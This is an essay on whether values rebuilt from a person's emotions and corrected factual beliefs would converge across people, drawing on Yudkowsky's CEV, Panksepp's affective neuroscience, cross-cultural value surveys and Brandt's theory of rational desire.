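# Would values rebuilt from emotions and true beliefs be shared?

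## The question and the procedure it asks about

Value reconstruction means rebuilding a person's values from their emotional responses and a corrected set of factual beliefs, without assuming any moral theory at the start. A moral theory is a set of explicit general principles for judging particular cases, such as the utilitarian principle that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Nobody has carried out the full procedure, because it requires a person who knows every relevant fact. Its outcome still matters because several philosophical theories of a person's good depend on it, as does coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the 2004 proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a powerful AI act on what people's idealised wishes agree on.

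Suppose a nurse, Ana, grew up in a strict church and became a utilitarian at university, and now gives up both doctrines. Her feelings don't change. She still winces when a patient is in pain, loves her brother more than other people's brothers, envies a colleague who got the better ward, enjoys card games, and is bored by the third identical evening in a row. Then she learns the truth about everything, including whether fish suffer, whether any god exists, what became of the money she gave to charity, and why her brother stopped calling. What would she care about then? If her colleague did the same, would they care about the same things?

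### Two predictions

One prediction is that Ana would care about other people for their own sake, would want play and variety as well as comfort, and would find that nearly everyone else had arrived at much the same values. Yudkowsky is the best-known writer on this side. *The penultimate book of rationality* (2018), a blog summary of his essays, describes his "Fun Theory", an attempt to work out what an ideal future would contain. It also lists the idea that rational preferences must reduce to one's own pleasure among the errors he attacks. He expects many values rather than one partly for evolutionary reasons. In *Thou Art Godshatter* he describes early humans plotting to get calories and sex without any concept of reproductive fitness, so people inherited a set of separate drives. His essay *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* discusses agreement through two imaginary people, Sally and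 Bob, who disagree about abortion. Sally believes that most humans, psychopaths excluded, would come to agree with her if they knew the facts she knows and had heard the same arguments.

The other prediction is that Ana would mainly look after herself, that her wants would contradict one another, and that she and her colleague would still disagree even if they knew every fact. Different people hold different parts of this view. Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, starts *Where do selfish values come from?* by observing that human values seem at least partly selfish. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Response to nostalgebraist* that innate drives lead people to want compassion and friendship for their own sake, and that some very capable people lack those drives. If Byrnes is right, no amount of facts would make such a person care.

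### What goes in

Ana keeps her pretheoretic intuitions as well as her emotions. These intuitions are immediate evaluative responses to cases, which she does not infer from a principle. In *Moral Intuition*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2013) gives the example of torturing a cat, which he immediately judges to be wrong without consulting his other beliefs. The response need not be instant, since a complicated case, like a complicated painting, can take time to absorb. An intuition also cannot be identified by its content alone. The belief that killing a person is wrong is an intuition if someone finds it immediately compelling, but a piece of doctrine if they deduce it from the principle that whatever God prohibits is wrong. In the second case, they would lose the belief if they gave up the principle.

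McMahan also warns against taking "pretheoretical" to mean that no theory has ever affected the response. That requirement would be too strong, because early religious teaching and long commitment to a moral theory both shape people's intuitions. Ana can stop believing her church's account of sin and still feel guilty on a Sunday morning, and the procedure includes that guilt among its inputs.

McMahan defends leaving moral theory out by comparing it with physics. People accept that physics overrules common sense about matter because physical theories predict and explain so much. No moral theory has a comparable record, and philosophers do not even agree on what would count as support for one. So when a strong intuition conflicts with a theory, it is hard to see why we should side with the theory. Peter Singer, whom McMahan quotes, took the opposite view in 1974. He proposed that we assume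 our particular moral judgements probably come from discarded religions, warped views of sex and customs that once helped a group survive, and that we forget about them. The procedure partly accommodates Singer's concern, since Ana, with her corrected beliefs, would know where each of her reactions came from. But a disreputable origin would not be enough for her to discard a reaction. She would have to find that, knowing the origin, she no longer had the reaction or no longer wanted to be guided by it.

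Ana can't start with general principles, but she can still arrive at them by the end. She might well reach what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, the state in which someone has adjusted their judgements about cases and their general principles until the two fit.

### The notation and its four questions

Some letters help to keep the parts of the procedure separate. Let E stand for a person's emotional and intuitive responses, B* for their beliefs after correction, R for the procedure by which they revise one in the light of the other, and V for the values that result. Then

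V = R(E, B*).

V consists of terminal values, the things a person values for their own sake. It excludes instrumental values, the things a person wants as a means to something else. If Ana wants money only because it buys time with her family, V includes that time but not the money. E differs from person to person, while B* is the same for everyone, except that each person also knows which person they are.

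In practice, E and R cannot be cleanly separated. *Outline of Possible Sources of Values* includes intuitions about particular situations, outcomes and moral principles, but also intuitions about method, such as what counts as correct moral reasoning and how to combine the sources. If Ana's sense of what makes a good argument is one of her intuitions, E partly determines R, and two people who react identically to every case could still revise their reactions differently.

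V is an example of idealised preferences, which are what a person would want under improved conditions such as full information and clear reasoning. A full-information account goes further and defines a person's good, or their values, as what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. We can ask what Ana would want without accepting that definition. Whether she would turn out selfish is a question about her psychology, and someone could answer it confidently while denying that the answer has any authority over her now.

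Four questions follow from the formula.

1. Does R settle? That is, does Ana reach a point after which more reflection changes nothing?
2. Does it settle in one place? If she had met the same arguments in another order, would she have ended up with the same V? A yes here is convergence within a person.
3. Do different people's E lead to the same V, or to similar ones? A yes here is convergence between people.
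4. Does V contain altruism, play and variety?

Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* lists six positions, all of which Dai considers plausible, and does not choose between them. At one end of the list, most intelligent beings come to share similar preferences because there are facts about what one should prefer. In two positions further down, no such facts exist. In the first of these, each person's reflection converges, so people can reasonably call the result their own real values. In the second, it diverges, and the outcome can depend on the order in which someone meets philosophical arguments, or on whether they drank coffee beforehand. Dai places Yudkowsky near the middle of the list, at the view that there are facts about how to turn emotions and drives into preferences, or possibly at the view that reflection merely converges for each individual. Neither view guarantees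 that Ana and her colleague would agree. A guarantee would also require human starting points to be similar enough, which one commenter on Dai's post took Yudkowsky to believe as well.

Even the grandest possibility on Dai's list would not settle the fourth question, because a preference could be universal and still have nothing to do with kindness or fun. The philosopher Richard Brandt, for example, defined wrong acts as those that any moral code favoured by all fully rational persons would prohibit. McMahan points out that such persons might favour the code that made them most comfortable, whatever it did to animals, in which case they would agree without much altruism. The table gives some other combinations.

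| Imagined outcome | Settles? | In one place? | Same for everyone? | Altruism, play and variety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone ends up kind, playful and fond of novelty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone ends up wanting calm pleasure for all, and nothing else | Yes | Yes | Yes | Altruism only |
| Each person ends up consistent, but Ana wants to help and her colleague wants fame | Yes | Yes | No | Varies by person |
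| The order of arguments decides how much weight each value gets, but kindness, play and variety always survive | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| People go round and round among several views | No | Does not arise | Does not arise | Does not arise |

The columns are not completely independent. A person whose reflection never settles has no endpoint to compare with anyone else's, and if Ana has several possible endpoints, an exact match with her colleague would be partly luck. Otherwise, an argument about one column has little bearing on the others. The fourth row is easy to overlook. Someone could show that human reflection depends heavily on the order of arguments without refuting most of the cheerful prediction.

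The fourth question also depends on E, however intelligent or knowledgeable the mind is. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, which is about AI, disputes the idea that any sufficiently smart mind would value novelty and variety. If the paper is right, Ana's taste for variety will be in V because boredom was in E, and a mind that never felt boredom could learn everything she learned without acquiring that taste.

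### Values alike in form and values with a common object

The word "same" in the third question is ambiguous. Suppose Ana and her colleague Ben both finish the procedure as pure egoists. Each would report the same terminal value, "my own welfare". But if both want the only promotion available, nothing they could learn would make them agree on who should get it. Their values have the same form but different objects, because each wants a different person's welfare. If both had finished with "everyone's welfare", their values would have the same object, and any remaining disagreement would be about how to achieve it.

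Let u(Ana) and u(Ben) be how well Ana and Ben fare in a possible state of the world. If both are egoists, Ana ranks states by u(Ana) and Ben ranks them by u(Ben). Two altruists would both rank states by u(Ana) + u(Ben), so their rankings would be identical.

Most people presumably fall in between. Suppose Ana and Ben each count their own welfare k times as heavily as the other's, and they must choose between a benefit for Ana and a benefit for Ben. Each will give way only if the other's benefit is more than k times as large as their own. With k = 10, they agree whenever one of them has over ten times as much at stake as the other, and otherwise each wants the benefit for themselves. With k = 1, they never disagree. So people who are all moderately selfish can agree on rescues and emergencies but still conflict over most ordinary things.

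Identical starting points do not remove the problem. A comment under *Where do selfish values come from?* imagines an egoist about to be copied. After the copying, one copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Beforehand, the egoist hopes the chooser will pick the two units, since both copies will be continuations of the egoist. But the copy who chooses is also an egoist, so it takes the one unit. The two copies have the same E and the same R, and they know the same facts except for which copy each of them is. Another commenter explains this by comparing "self" in a person's goals to a file offset, a number that tells a computer how far into its storage to look and that points to different data on a different machine.

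The same thing happens with groups. Byrnes discusses a soldier imagined by the blogger nostalgebraist. The soldier knows that he would be fighting for the other army if he had been born across the border, but he keeps fighting for his own. Nostalgebraist offers the picture as a criticism, while Byrnes accepts it as a fair description of how values work, including his own. Soldiers on both sides hold a value of the same form, "my side should win", and neither is missing a fact.

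Peaceful behaviour is also weak evidence that people value the same things. Byrnes points out that companies use contracts, escrow and audited accounts to cooperate all the time while each pursues its own profit. Fully informed egoists could presumably do the same, and an observer might mistake them for altruists while the contracts were in force. Dai sets bargains aside because he is asking what people should value, not how they might compromise.

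### A 2010 exchange

In 2010, people debated this question on LessWrong, a discussion site where Yudkowsky published many of his essays. One participant objected that morality could hardly be "a specific set of values" when humans have long fought about which values are moral. Another replied that it was "a common thesis here" that most humans would make the same moral judgements if they agreed on all the facts and reasoned better. On this view, people share terminal values and disagree about instrumental ones. *Convergence and Compromise*, a later essay on the prospects for moral agreement, gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences for society. The essay accepts that much disagreement is of this kind but still predicts only very limited convergence.

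Some readers on the site disagreed with the thesis. One thought it not at all unlikely that "some people are intrinsically selfish to some degree" and that their extrapolated wishes would be quite different. This reader had assumed that CEV would have to solve a problem of cooperation between conflicting moral systems. Another found the thesis implausible because brains are complicated and could not all imply exactly the same preference, but accepted that most people's preferences are roughly similar and differ in the details. These are different objections. The second could be right even if nobody were selfish, and in a world of egoists, everyone's preferences would have much the same form, since each person would seek their own welfare.

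Another participant suggested that the thesis might hold if people were also "fully capable of modifying their own moral intuitions", and saw raising children as a crude version of this, in which each generation drops some of the values it no longer endorses. That changes the procedure, because people who can rewrite E as they please can agree on anything by rewriting until they match. Their agreement would then be little evidence of the feelings they began with. The thesis has real content only if E changes no more than learning the truth and reflecting on it would change it, and in that case much depends on what human emotions contain to begin with.

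## What human emotions supply as a starting point

Ana gives up her doctrines but keeps her emotions. Evolution shaped those emotions because they helped her ancestors survive and reproduce, so a stricter person might object that she should discard them too and work out what matters by reason alone.

In *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008), Yudkowsky describes his younger self, who thought he knew nothing about morality and could not trust the evolutionary process that had produced him. He thought morality might require human extinction, and he expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to find the right answer. He later decided this position was incoherent, because nobody can build a machine to answer a question without some idea of what would count as an answer.

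He draws a comparison with science. A scientist may change even their definition of evidence after reading a proof about probability, but only because something already in their brain makes the proof persuasive. In the same way, someone who discards every evolved response also discards what would let them recognise a good moral argument. They also lose their grounds for distrusting evolution, since the feeling that evolution is a poor source of morality is itself one of their moral intuitions.

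This shows that Ana needs some starting point, but not that she needs all of her emotions. She could keep her sympathy, for example, and use it to reject her envy. Yudkowsky goes further and asks why we should not also provisionally accept that joy is better than sorrow. One commenter replied that "why not" is never a good enough reason to accept anything. Another said that a mind with no values could still reason about what would suit an agent who wanted money. That is true, but such a mind would not itself want money or anything else, so it would still have no terminal values.

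### The stone tablet

Yudkowsky asks his younger self to imagine a morality that no human could find appealing, however good the arguments. He asks what would make it a morality rather than a stone tablet with "Thou shalt murder" written on it. A commenter, Kip Werking, replied that our own intuitions are just as arbitrary, because we discover them rather than choose them, and it makes no difference in principle whether we find them on a tablet or in our DNA. Someone answered that a person cannot renounce their "own operating system", and the reply to this was that being in our DNA is neither necessary nor sufficient for being moral.

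If Ana dug up the tablet, reading it would give her no inclination to murder anyone. Before obeying it, she would want a reason that appealed to something she already cared about. Her wince at a patient's pain moves her without any further reason. Her intuitions therefore differ from the tablet in that they already move her, but Werking was asking about justification. If evolution had given a creature an urge to murder as immediate as Ana's wince, Yudkowsky's argument would equally imply that the creature should start from that urge.

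I think both of them are right. Ana cannot avoid starting from responses she did not choose, but that does not justify them. Value reconstruction needs only the first point, but its result then depends heavily on the responses evolution and upbringing happened to give her.

### Seven emotional systems

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp spent nearly five decades mapping the emotional circuits of mammals. Panksepp (2011), in *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans*, lists seven systems, with capital letters to distinguish the brain circuits from the everyday words:

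- SEEKING drives exploration and the pursuit of goals.
- RAGE drives attack when something restrains or thwarts the animal.
- FEAR drives freezing and escape.
- LUST drives mating.
- CARE drives the feeding and protection of young.
- PANIC/GRIEF produces distress at separation.
- PLAY drives rough-and-tumble play.

He offers five kinds of evidence. A weak electric current at certain points deep in the brain produces a whole pattern of emotional behaviour. These points are in corresponding places in every mammal tested. The behaviours persist in animals whose neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that supports thought and planning, was removed early in life. Animals will work to turn the current on or off, depending on which emotional system it stimulates. And people stimulated at similar sites report feelings that match the animals' behaviour.

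The fourth kind matters most here, because values depend on states that are good or bad for whoever is in them. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* (Davis and Montag, 2019) describes an experiment from Panksepp's doctoral research, in which he used stimulation to produce two kinds of attack in rats, an angry attack on another rat and a quiet, predatory bite at a mouse. The rats worked to switch off the current that produced the angry attack, but worked to get more of the current that produced the bite. Researchers now assign the angry attack to RAGE and the bite to SEEKING.

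Other experiments show how the RAGE circuit is organised. Fernandez de Molina and Hunsperger evoked rage in cats from three places, from highest to lowest: the amygdala, the hypothalamus and the periaqueductal grey, a region of the midbrain. Damage to the periaqueductal grey abolished the rage they could evoke from the two higher places, but the periaqueductal grey could still produce rage without them. Cats with small lesions in the periaqueductal grey no longer hissed at a dog or attacked it.

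*Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* (Adolphs, 2026) discusses a well-known human case relevant to FEAR, a patient called S.M. who lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain. She handled snakes and spiders and did not learn to fear a signal that came before something unpleasant. She seemed not to feel fear, but she could still describe what frightens people and how frightened people behave.

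The work on PANIC/GRIEF began when Panksepp noticed that opioid addicts in withdrawal resembled people after a broken relationship. He guessed that the brain's own opioids might underlie social attachment. His group then showed that low doses of morphine reduced crying in puppies separated from their companions, and later mapped the brain sites that produce such cries in guinea pigs.

The evidence for LUST, CARE and PLAY includes studies of rats that lost their cortex soon after birth. Females could still mate, and six out of eight raised their litters successfully, cleaning and suckling their pups as usual. Young rats without a cortex also played about as much as others. *Affect before diagnosis* (White, 2026) describes a class in which sixteen graduate students watched a pair of rats for half an hour and tried to tell which one had no cortex. Twelve chose wrongly, mostly because the rat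 without a cortex seemed more interested in the world. But after much smaller lesions deeper in the brain, in one part of the thalamus, rats pinned each other 73% less often and invited play less.

These experiments are better evidence that emotion has deep, ancient roots than that there are exactly seven systems. If a rat presses a lever for more current, the current presumably feels good, but that does not show whether CARE feels different from PLAY. Panksepp accepts that such results do not reveal exactly what an animal feels, and Davis and Montag say much more research is needed before anyone can be sure how many distinct feelings exist.

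### What the systems could support

This list does not clearly support either prediction about Ana. The table gives some plausible ways each system could contribute to altruism, play and variety, or to less attractive values.

| System | Could support | Could also support |
|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Curiosity and a taste for variety | Pursuit of advantage, and predation |
| RAGE | Anger on behalf of someone wronged | Revenge |
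| FEAR | Concern for safety | Exclusion of strangers |
| LUST | Lasting love | Jealousy and rivalry |
| CARE | Altruism | Favouring one's own children |
| PANIC/GRIEF | Loyalty and shared mourning | Indifference to people outside the circle |
| PLAY | Play and friendship | A need to win |

PLAY is less innocent than it sounds, because its functions probably include learning about social hierarchies and learning to cope with defeat, as well as having fun, according to *The Role of Nature and Nurture for Individual Differences*. SEEKING can also be enjoyable while an animal does harm, as it presumably was for the rat that worked for more current while biting a mouse.

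CARE is the most obvious source of altruism, but it evolved for looking after offspring. Panksepp describes the emotional circuits as initially "objectless", because only a few stimuli activate them before an animal has learned anything. Experience then connects them to particular individuals and situations. Ana's tenderness became attached to her brother, and Ben's might have become attached to his daughter. If the hospital had one bed left, the same system would lead each of them to want it for a different patient.

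Learning can also extend these systems. Panksepp thinks it lets LUST become love, and lets CARE and PLAY hold friendships together. He also thinks empathy and principles of justice develop through social experience. He explains envy, shame, guilt and resentment in a similar way, as mixtures of basic feelings with thoughts and memories. So neither Ana's envy of the colleague with the better ward nor her sense of fairness would be one of the seven systems, and both would depend partly on how she grew up.

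### Is the desire for dominance innate?

If people have a built-in desire to outrank others, the gloomier prediction is more plausible, because not everyone can be on top. Panksepp left dominance off his list because he thought animals learn it. Toronchuk and Ellis (2013), in *Affective Neuronal Selection*, propose adding both dominance and a disgust system that originally protected animals from infection and toxins. They point out that researchers have studied rank in fish, reptiles and crayfish, which suggests an ancient origin. In their account, a dominance system also limits fighting, since animals that know their rank have less need to fight over every meal or mate.

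Davis and Montag (2026), in *Shedding light on social dominance within the affective neuroscience personality scales*, defend Panksepp's view with questionnaires from 425 native English speakers and 338 fluent non-native speakers. They measured dominance by asking people about liking to be in charge, needing to win games and needing to outperform peers. People who scored higher on dominance tended to score higher on anger, with correlations of 0.36 in the first group and 0.42 in the second. They also tended to score slightly lower on care, with correlations of −0.15 and −0.22, and slightly higher on seeking. Davis and Montag conclude that people learn to use anger to get what they want, and so acquire an urge to dominate.

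Questionnaires cannot show that dominance is learned, because the same correlations could appear if it were innate. The paper's animal evidence is also weaker than it looks. Puppies start to take control of a bone at five weeks, long before sexual maturity, which the authors take as a sign of learning. But play and fear also appear early, and the authors count both as innate. Young rhesus monkeys acquire their mother's rank, so they do learn their place, but they may not have to learn to care about having a high one. A better argument is that animals will switch off stimulation that makes them angry but willingly exert control over others, so dominance is probably not just anger.

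Whether the urge to dominate is innate or learned matters less for Ana than for comparisons between people. A learned urge to outrank her colleagues would be as much a part of her starting point as an innate one. But if the urge is innate, almost everyone will start with some version of it, while a learned urge could be strong in one family or culture and weak in another.

### Do basic emotions exist?

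Some researchers reject the idea of a short list of basic emotions. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls argues for classifying emotions by the specific reward or punishment involved, how it comes about and what the person can do about it, which would give many more than seven.

According to the theory of constructed emotion, the brain's main job is to regulate the body, and people make emotions out of bodily states by using concepts they have learned. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* (2026) explains that, on this theory, "fear" is a name for a varied set of experiences that share no single pattern of thought, behaviour or bodily response.

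van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023), in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, review the evidence on both sides. In one experiment, participants saw happy or angry faces for 30 milliseconds, followed immediately by neutral faces. They did not consciously notice the emotional faces, but their own facial muscles still reacted to match. That fits the idea of fast, built-in responses. On the other hand, a meta-analysis of brain imaging found that fear, disgust, anger and sadness do not each have their own region of the brain, although supporters of basic emotions have since stopped looking for one. People from a remote society also used the standard emotion words less often than Americans did when labelling faces, and sorted the faces into different piles. Yet words may matter less than constructionists suppose. American adults managed to learn three emotion categories for which English has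 no word, and supplying them with labels did not help.

The review concludes that one theory describes emotion and the other describes feeling. Adolphs draws a similar line between emotional states, which depend on deep brain structures in humans and other animals, and emotion concepts, which depend on the human cortex. The case of S.M. supports this distinction, because she had the concept of fear but lacked much of the state. But Adolphs only partly agrees with Panksepp. He doubts that the brain's reward system, which is central to SEEKING, is an emotion system at all, because it can produce such a wide range of behaviour.

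If constructionists are right, Ana's guilt on a Sunday morning may have no exact counterpart in someone who grew up elsewhere, which makes their starting points harder to compare. But the theory is compatible with people everywhere being distressed by a crying child, and Ana can want her brother to be well whether or not CARE is a single circuit.

### The argument from shared design

Evolutionary psychologists have a more general reason to expect similar starting points. Yudkowsky sets it out in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). Complicated biological machinery needs many genes to work together. Suppose that it needs six, and that each is present in one tenth of the population. The chance that a given person has all six is

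0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Natural selection can hardly favour machinery that almost never works. It has to build the machinery gradually, with the first gene becoming nearly universal before a second gene that depends on it gains much advantage. So one bird may have slightly smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. If emotions are complicated machinery too, nearly everyone should have the same ones. Yudkowsky allows one exception, for differences between the sexes where selection pushed them in opposite directions.

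He supports this with the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals, traits so common that nobody reports them when describing a newly discovered tribe. The list includes humour, storytelling and promises, which fit the optimistic prediction, but it also includes sexual jealousy.

Commenters found several gaps in the argument. The first gene does not have to be nearly universal. If a fifth of the population has it, the second gene still gives an advantage in a fifth of cases and can spread if it does no harm in the others. Some traits are advantageous only while they are rare, so selection keeps a mixture in the population, as it does with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. A talent for exploiting trusting people might be one such trait, since it becomes less useful as trust disappears. Different environments can also cause people with similar genes to develop differently.

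*The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010) adds an argument from a book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending. They accept that there has probably been too little time for new complex adaptations to evolve since humans spread out from their ancestral environment, but they argue that minor ones can spread quickly and have powerful effects. This argument doesn't imply that anyone has an entirely new emotion, but it allows for large differences in how strongly people feel the emotions they share.

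Those differences could be enough to keep people apart. Suppose that Ana and Ben both feel pity and anger, and that each decides whether to punish a thief by weighing one feeling against the other. The punishment would satisfy anger by 2 units and offend pity by 1. Ana gives pity a weight of 3 and anger a weight of 1, while Ben does the reverse. Then

Ana: (1 × 2) − (3 × 1) = −1

Ben: (3 × 2) − (1 × 1) = 5.

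Ana opposes the punishment and Ben supports it, though they have the same emotional machinery and agree on all the facts about the thief. We can infer from their shared design that both weights are probably above zero, but we can infer very little about their size.

One commenter said that in moral arguments it is hard to tell someone their view is contrary to human nature, because they are human and they hold it.

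### Culture inside intuitions

Early teaching shapes intuitions, as McMahan observed, and people may not be able to tell their acquired responses from their innate ones. For example, a child may grow up with rules about which rooms, foods and bodily states are clean, and learn them gradually, mostly by taking part in daily routines. Years later, the adult sees someone break one of these rules and immediately senses that something is wrong. This response seems as untaught as a response to cruelty.

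A reader of Yudkowsky's essays suggested that growing up on science fiction and Modern Orthodox Judaism might have given Yudkowsky unusual terminal values, because young people seem able to pick up many different moral concerns, including who belongs to their group and what is pure. If so, some of his intuitions about what humans want may be peculiar to him.

This makes it hard to find a common human starting point by introspection. Ana cannot observe what her feelings would be like without her upbringing, because she has never had them without it. Part of what people share may be a readiness to learn. Perhaps every child is ready to acquire some idea of purity and some idea of "us", and the local culture determines which foods and which people these ideas cover.

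Panksepp's view of the brain readily allows for this. He regarded the neocortex as essentially a blank slate at birth, and Davis and Montag support him with studies in which people who had been blind from an early age read braille using parts of the brain that normally process vision. This is impressive evidence that experience can reorganise the cortex, but it doesn't show that experience can change whether cruelty feels wrong as easily as it can change how the brain processes the senses.

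### What surveys of values find

In the best-known attempt to measure agreement across countries, researchers asked people how important various values were to them. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared the average rankings in representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, then checked the pattern against schoolteachers in 56 nations and college students in 54. They found similar average rankings nearly everywhere.

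| Position in the average ranking | Values |
|---|---|
| Most important | Benevolence, self-direction, universalism |
| In between | Security, conformity, achievement, hedonism |
| Least important | Power, tradition, stimulation |

In this research, benevolence means concern for people one is close to, and universalism means concern for the welfare of everyone and of nature. Both rank high and power ranks low, which gives some support to the idea that Ana would be altruistic. Stimulation, which means excitement and novelty, ranks low, and that is some evidence against the idea that she would prize variety. But self-direction includes creating and exploring, so people may want new things to do and understand without wanting thrills. People can also rank novelty low and still value it enough to hate living the same day over and over.

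The agreement in *Value hierarchies across cultures* is between averages, which can hide a lot of disagreement between individuals. For example, everyone in one country might rate benevolence at 5 and power at 3. In a second country, half the people might rate benevolence at 7 and power at 1, and the other half benevolence at 3 and power at 5. The two countries would have identical averages, yet half the people in the second would care more about power than about being good to those around them.

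The survey's respondents also still had their religions, moral theories and false beliefs, so their answers are closer to what Ana would have said before the procedure than to what she feels without her doctrines. Some will have given the answer that sounded best. Even those who sincerely agree on benevolence agree only in form, since each is thinking of their own family and friends.

Averages are least informative about people who lack a response that most others have. Psychopaths, who feel little pity or remorse, are the usual example, and Yudkowsky's Sally leaves them out of her prediction. Such a gap can remain even when the person understands the missing response. S.M. knew what fear was and what caused it, but she was not afraid of snakes. A psychopath might understand pity just as well and still feel little of it.

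Pity varies from person to person and from one situation to another, so leaving psychopaths out is not simple. Sally would have to decide how little pity a person can feel before she stops counting them, and wherever she draws the line, someone just above it will feel only slightly more pity than someone she has excluded.

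## What correcting a person's beliefs does to their values

The procedure has two inputs, Ana's emotions and a set of true beliefs. How the true beliefs affect each of her attitudes depends on whether that attitude rested on a false belief. Four of her attitudes serve as examples.

She wants to keep giving £20 a month to a charity that she believes pays for children's eye operations. She hates Clara, her brother's wife, because she thinks Clara told him to stop calling. She is afraid of dogs because a large one knocked her down when she was five. She also likes sour cherries.

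Ana then learns that the charity spends nearly all the donations it receives on advertising for more. She learns that Clara had been begging her husband to ring his sister, but he had lost his job and was too ashamed. She already knew that the dogs on her street are harmless. About the cherries, she learns their chemistry, their price and how the human tongue evolved.

| Attitude | What it rests on | After correction |
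|---|---|---|
| Wish to give to the charity | A false belief about means | Disappears, but the wish to help children remains |
| Hatred of Clara | A false belief about a person | Loses its reason and probably fades |
| Fear of dogs | An association | Stays |
| Liking for sour cherries | No belief | Stays |

The wish to give was instrumental all along. Suppose Ana values one child's sight at 10, in arbitrary units, and thinks a year of payments has a 0.8 chance of saving it. Her wish to pay then has a strength of

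0.8 × 10 = 8.

When she learns that the real chance is 0.01, it falls to

0.01 × 10 = 0.1.

Only the probability has changed. She still values the child's sight at 10, so she looks for a better charity. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, gives a more everyday example. A friend asks you for orange juice, but you find only lemonade in the refrigerator. You bring the lemonade because you think your friend would want it if they knew there was no orange juice.

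Ana's hatred of Clara served no further goal, but it depended on the false belief that Clara had taken her brother away. Correcting that belief should end the hatred, though Ana may still stiffen for a few weeks when she hears Clara's voice. If she still hated Clara ten years later, and now said it was because of Clara's laugh, we would suspect that the belief had never been the main reason for her hatred. Correction can also create new attitudes, so true beliefs won't necessarily make people fonder of one another. Ana might now be angry with her brother for letting her worry, and if she had learned that a friend was stealing from her, she would have come to see that friend as an enemy.

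Correcting a person's beliefs doesn't remove her fear of dogs if the fear never depended on a mistake. She says that next door's labrador won't bite, but she still crosses the road to avoid it. Philosophers call an emotion like this recalcitrant because it persists against the person's own judgement.

The cherries illustrate David Hume's claim that we cannot get our ends from reason alone. We use reason to find out what is true and what causes what. A liking is not a claim about the world, so no discovery can contradict it. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume allowed that we can call a passion unreasonable in two cases, when it is based on a belief in something that does not exist and when we choose means that will not achieve our end. Ana's hatred is roughly the first case and her donation is the second, but her liking for cherries is neither.

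Ana might still never enjoy a cherry again if she learned that one in ten contained a worm. Hume can accept this, because learning about the worms would put her off cherries without showing that she was wrong to like the taste. Facts can also create likings in the same way. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) imagines that he has never tasted pineapple and has no desire for it, but would love it if he tried it. So Ana's corrected beliefs have to include what things are like, and she may have to try some things to find out.

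### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt built a theory on these effects in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He wanted to criticise desires using only facts and logic, without assuming that anything was good or bad. He proposed that a person repeatedly call to mind the information relevant to a desire, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. He called this cognitive psychotherapy, although it is not any particular therapist's method.

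Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the test applies to intrinsic desires, Brandt's counterpart to terminal values. It would apply to Ana's liking for cherries but not to her wish to give to the charity. Brandt excluded from the test anything that might bring in somebody else's values, including the prestige of the person giving the information, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificial relaxation. A distinguished doctor who told Ana that her fear was silly would break the rules against prestige and evaluative language.

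Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this treatment or if the treatment would produce it, and irrational if it would not survive. Every intrinsic desire is therefore one or the other. Calling a desire rational does not mean that the person ought to have it. Brandt proposed that philosophers could replace talk of what is "good" with talk of what people rationally desire.

*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter about his theory, describes the treatment as an attempt to undo associations from childhood. Ana would first have come to fear the dog that knocked her down because she associated it with the painful fall (conditioning by contiguity), and then to fear other animals that resembled it (stimulus generalisation). To reverse this, she would repeatedly picture the labrador asleep in the sun, in as much detail as she could, and notice everything that distinguishes it from the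 first dog. If her fear went away after she had done this many times, it was irrational.

The treatment might also help when someone knows a fact but is not moved by it. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* gives the example of a 20-year-old who knows that at 60 they will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but finds 60 too far away to worry about. Vivid, repeated reminders might remove a desire that knowing the fact did not change.

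But if Ana's fear never goes away, Brandt has to call it rational. He accepted this, writing that some attitudes learned early in life may resist every attempt to remove them. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake. He points to the alcoholic who has lost his family, job and friends, knows exactly why, and still wants to drink. That desire is rational by Brandt's definition. Sennett suggests that three categories would be more natural: irrational desires, which the treatment changes; rational desires, which it creates or strengthens; and non-rational desires, which it doesn't affect. Ana's liking for cherries would be non-rational.

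Value reconstruction doesn't need to call any values "rational", since it asks only which values would be left after a person's beliefs were corrected. But Brandt's test doesn't consider whether the person wants to keep the desires that survive it. Ana can still be afraid of dogs while wishing she weren't, and then she has no reason to count avoiding dogs among her terminal values. The alcoholic may feel the same about drink.

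The treatment also seems unlikely to give people a motive they lacked. Brandt argued that people who had gone through it would choose to live under a utilitarian moral code. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* attributes that choice mainly to benevolence they would have had anyway. If that is right, learning the facts would not make an unkind person kind, though it might leave Ana's kindness intact.

### Does the information do the work?

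Brandt relied on research showing that therapies that include facts and reasoning can change what people want. Sennett points out that many of those therapies also use relaxation or hypnosis, which Brandt excluded, and the facts might have little effect without them. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which aims to replace patients' harmful beliefs, raises a similar doubt. *Know Thyself?* accepts that the therapy works but argues that changing those beliefs may not be the reason. So even if Ana lost her fear after weeks of picturing the labrador, she might have lost it through practice at staying calm.

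Drugs and conditioning can change desires too, so Sennett asks why a desire's response to facts should reveal more about it than its response to a pill. One answer is that the facts are about the thing Ana wants, while the pill would work whatever she wanted. This answer fits the cases of the charity and Clara. It fits the case of the dogs less well, because she already believed the facts and her desire changed only through repetition.

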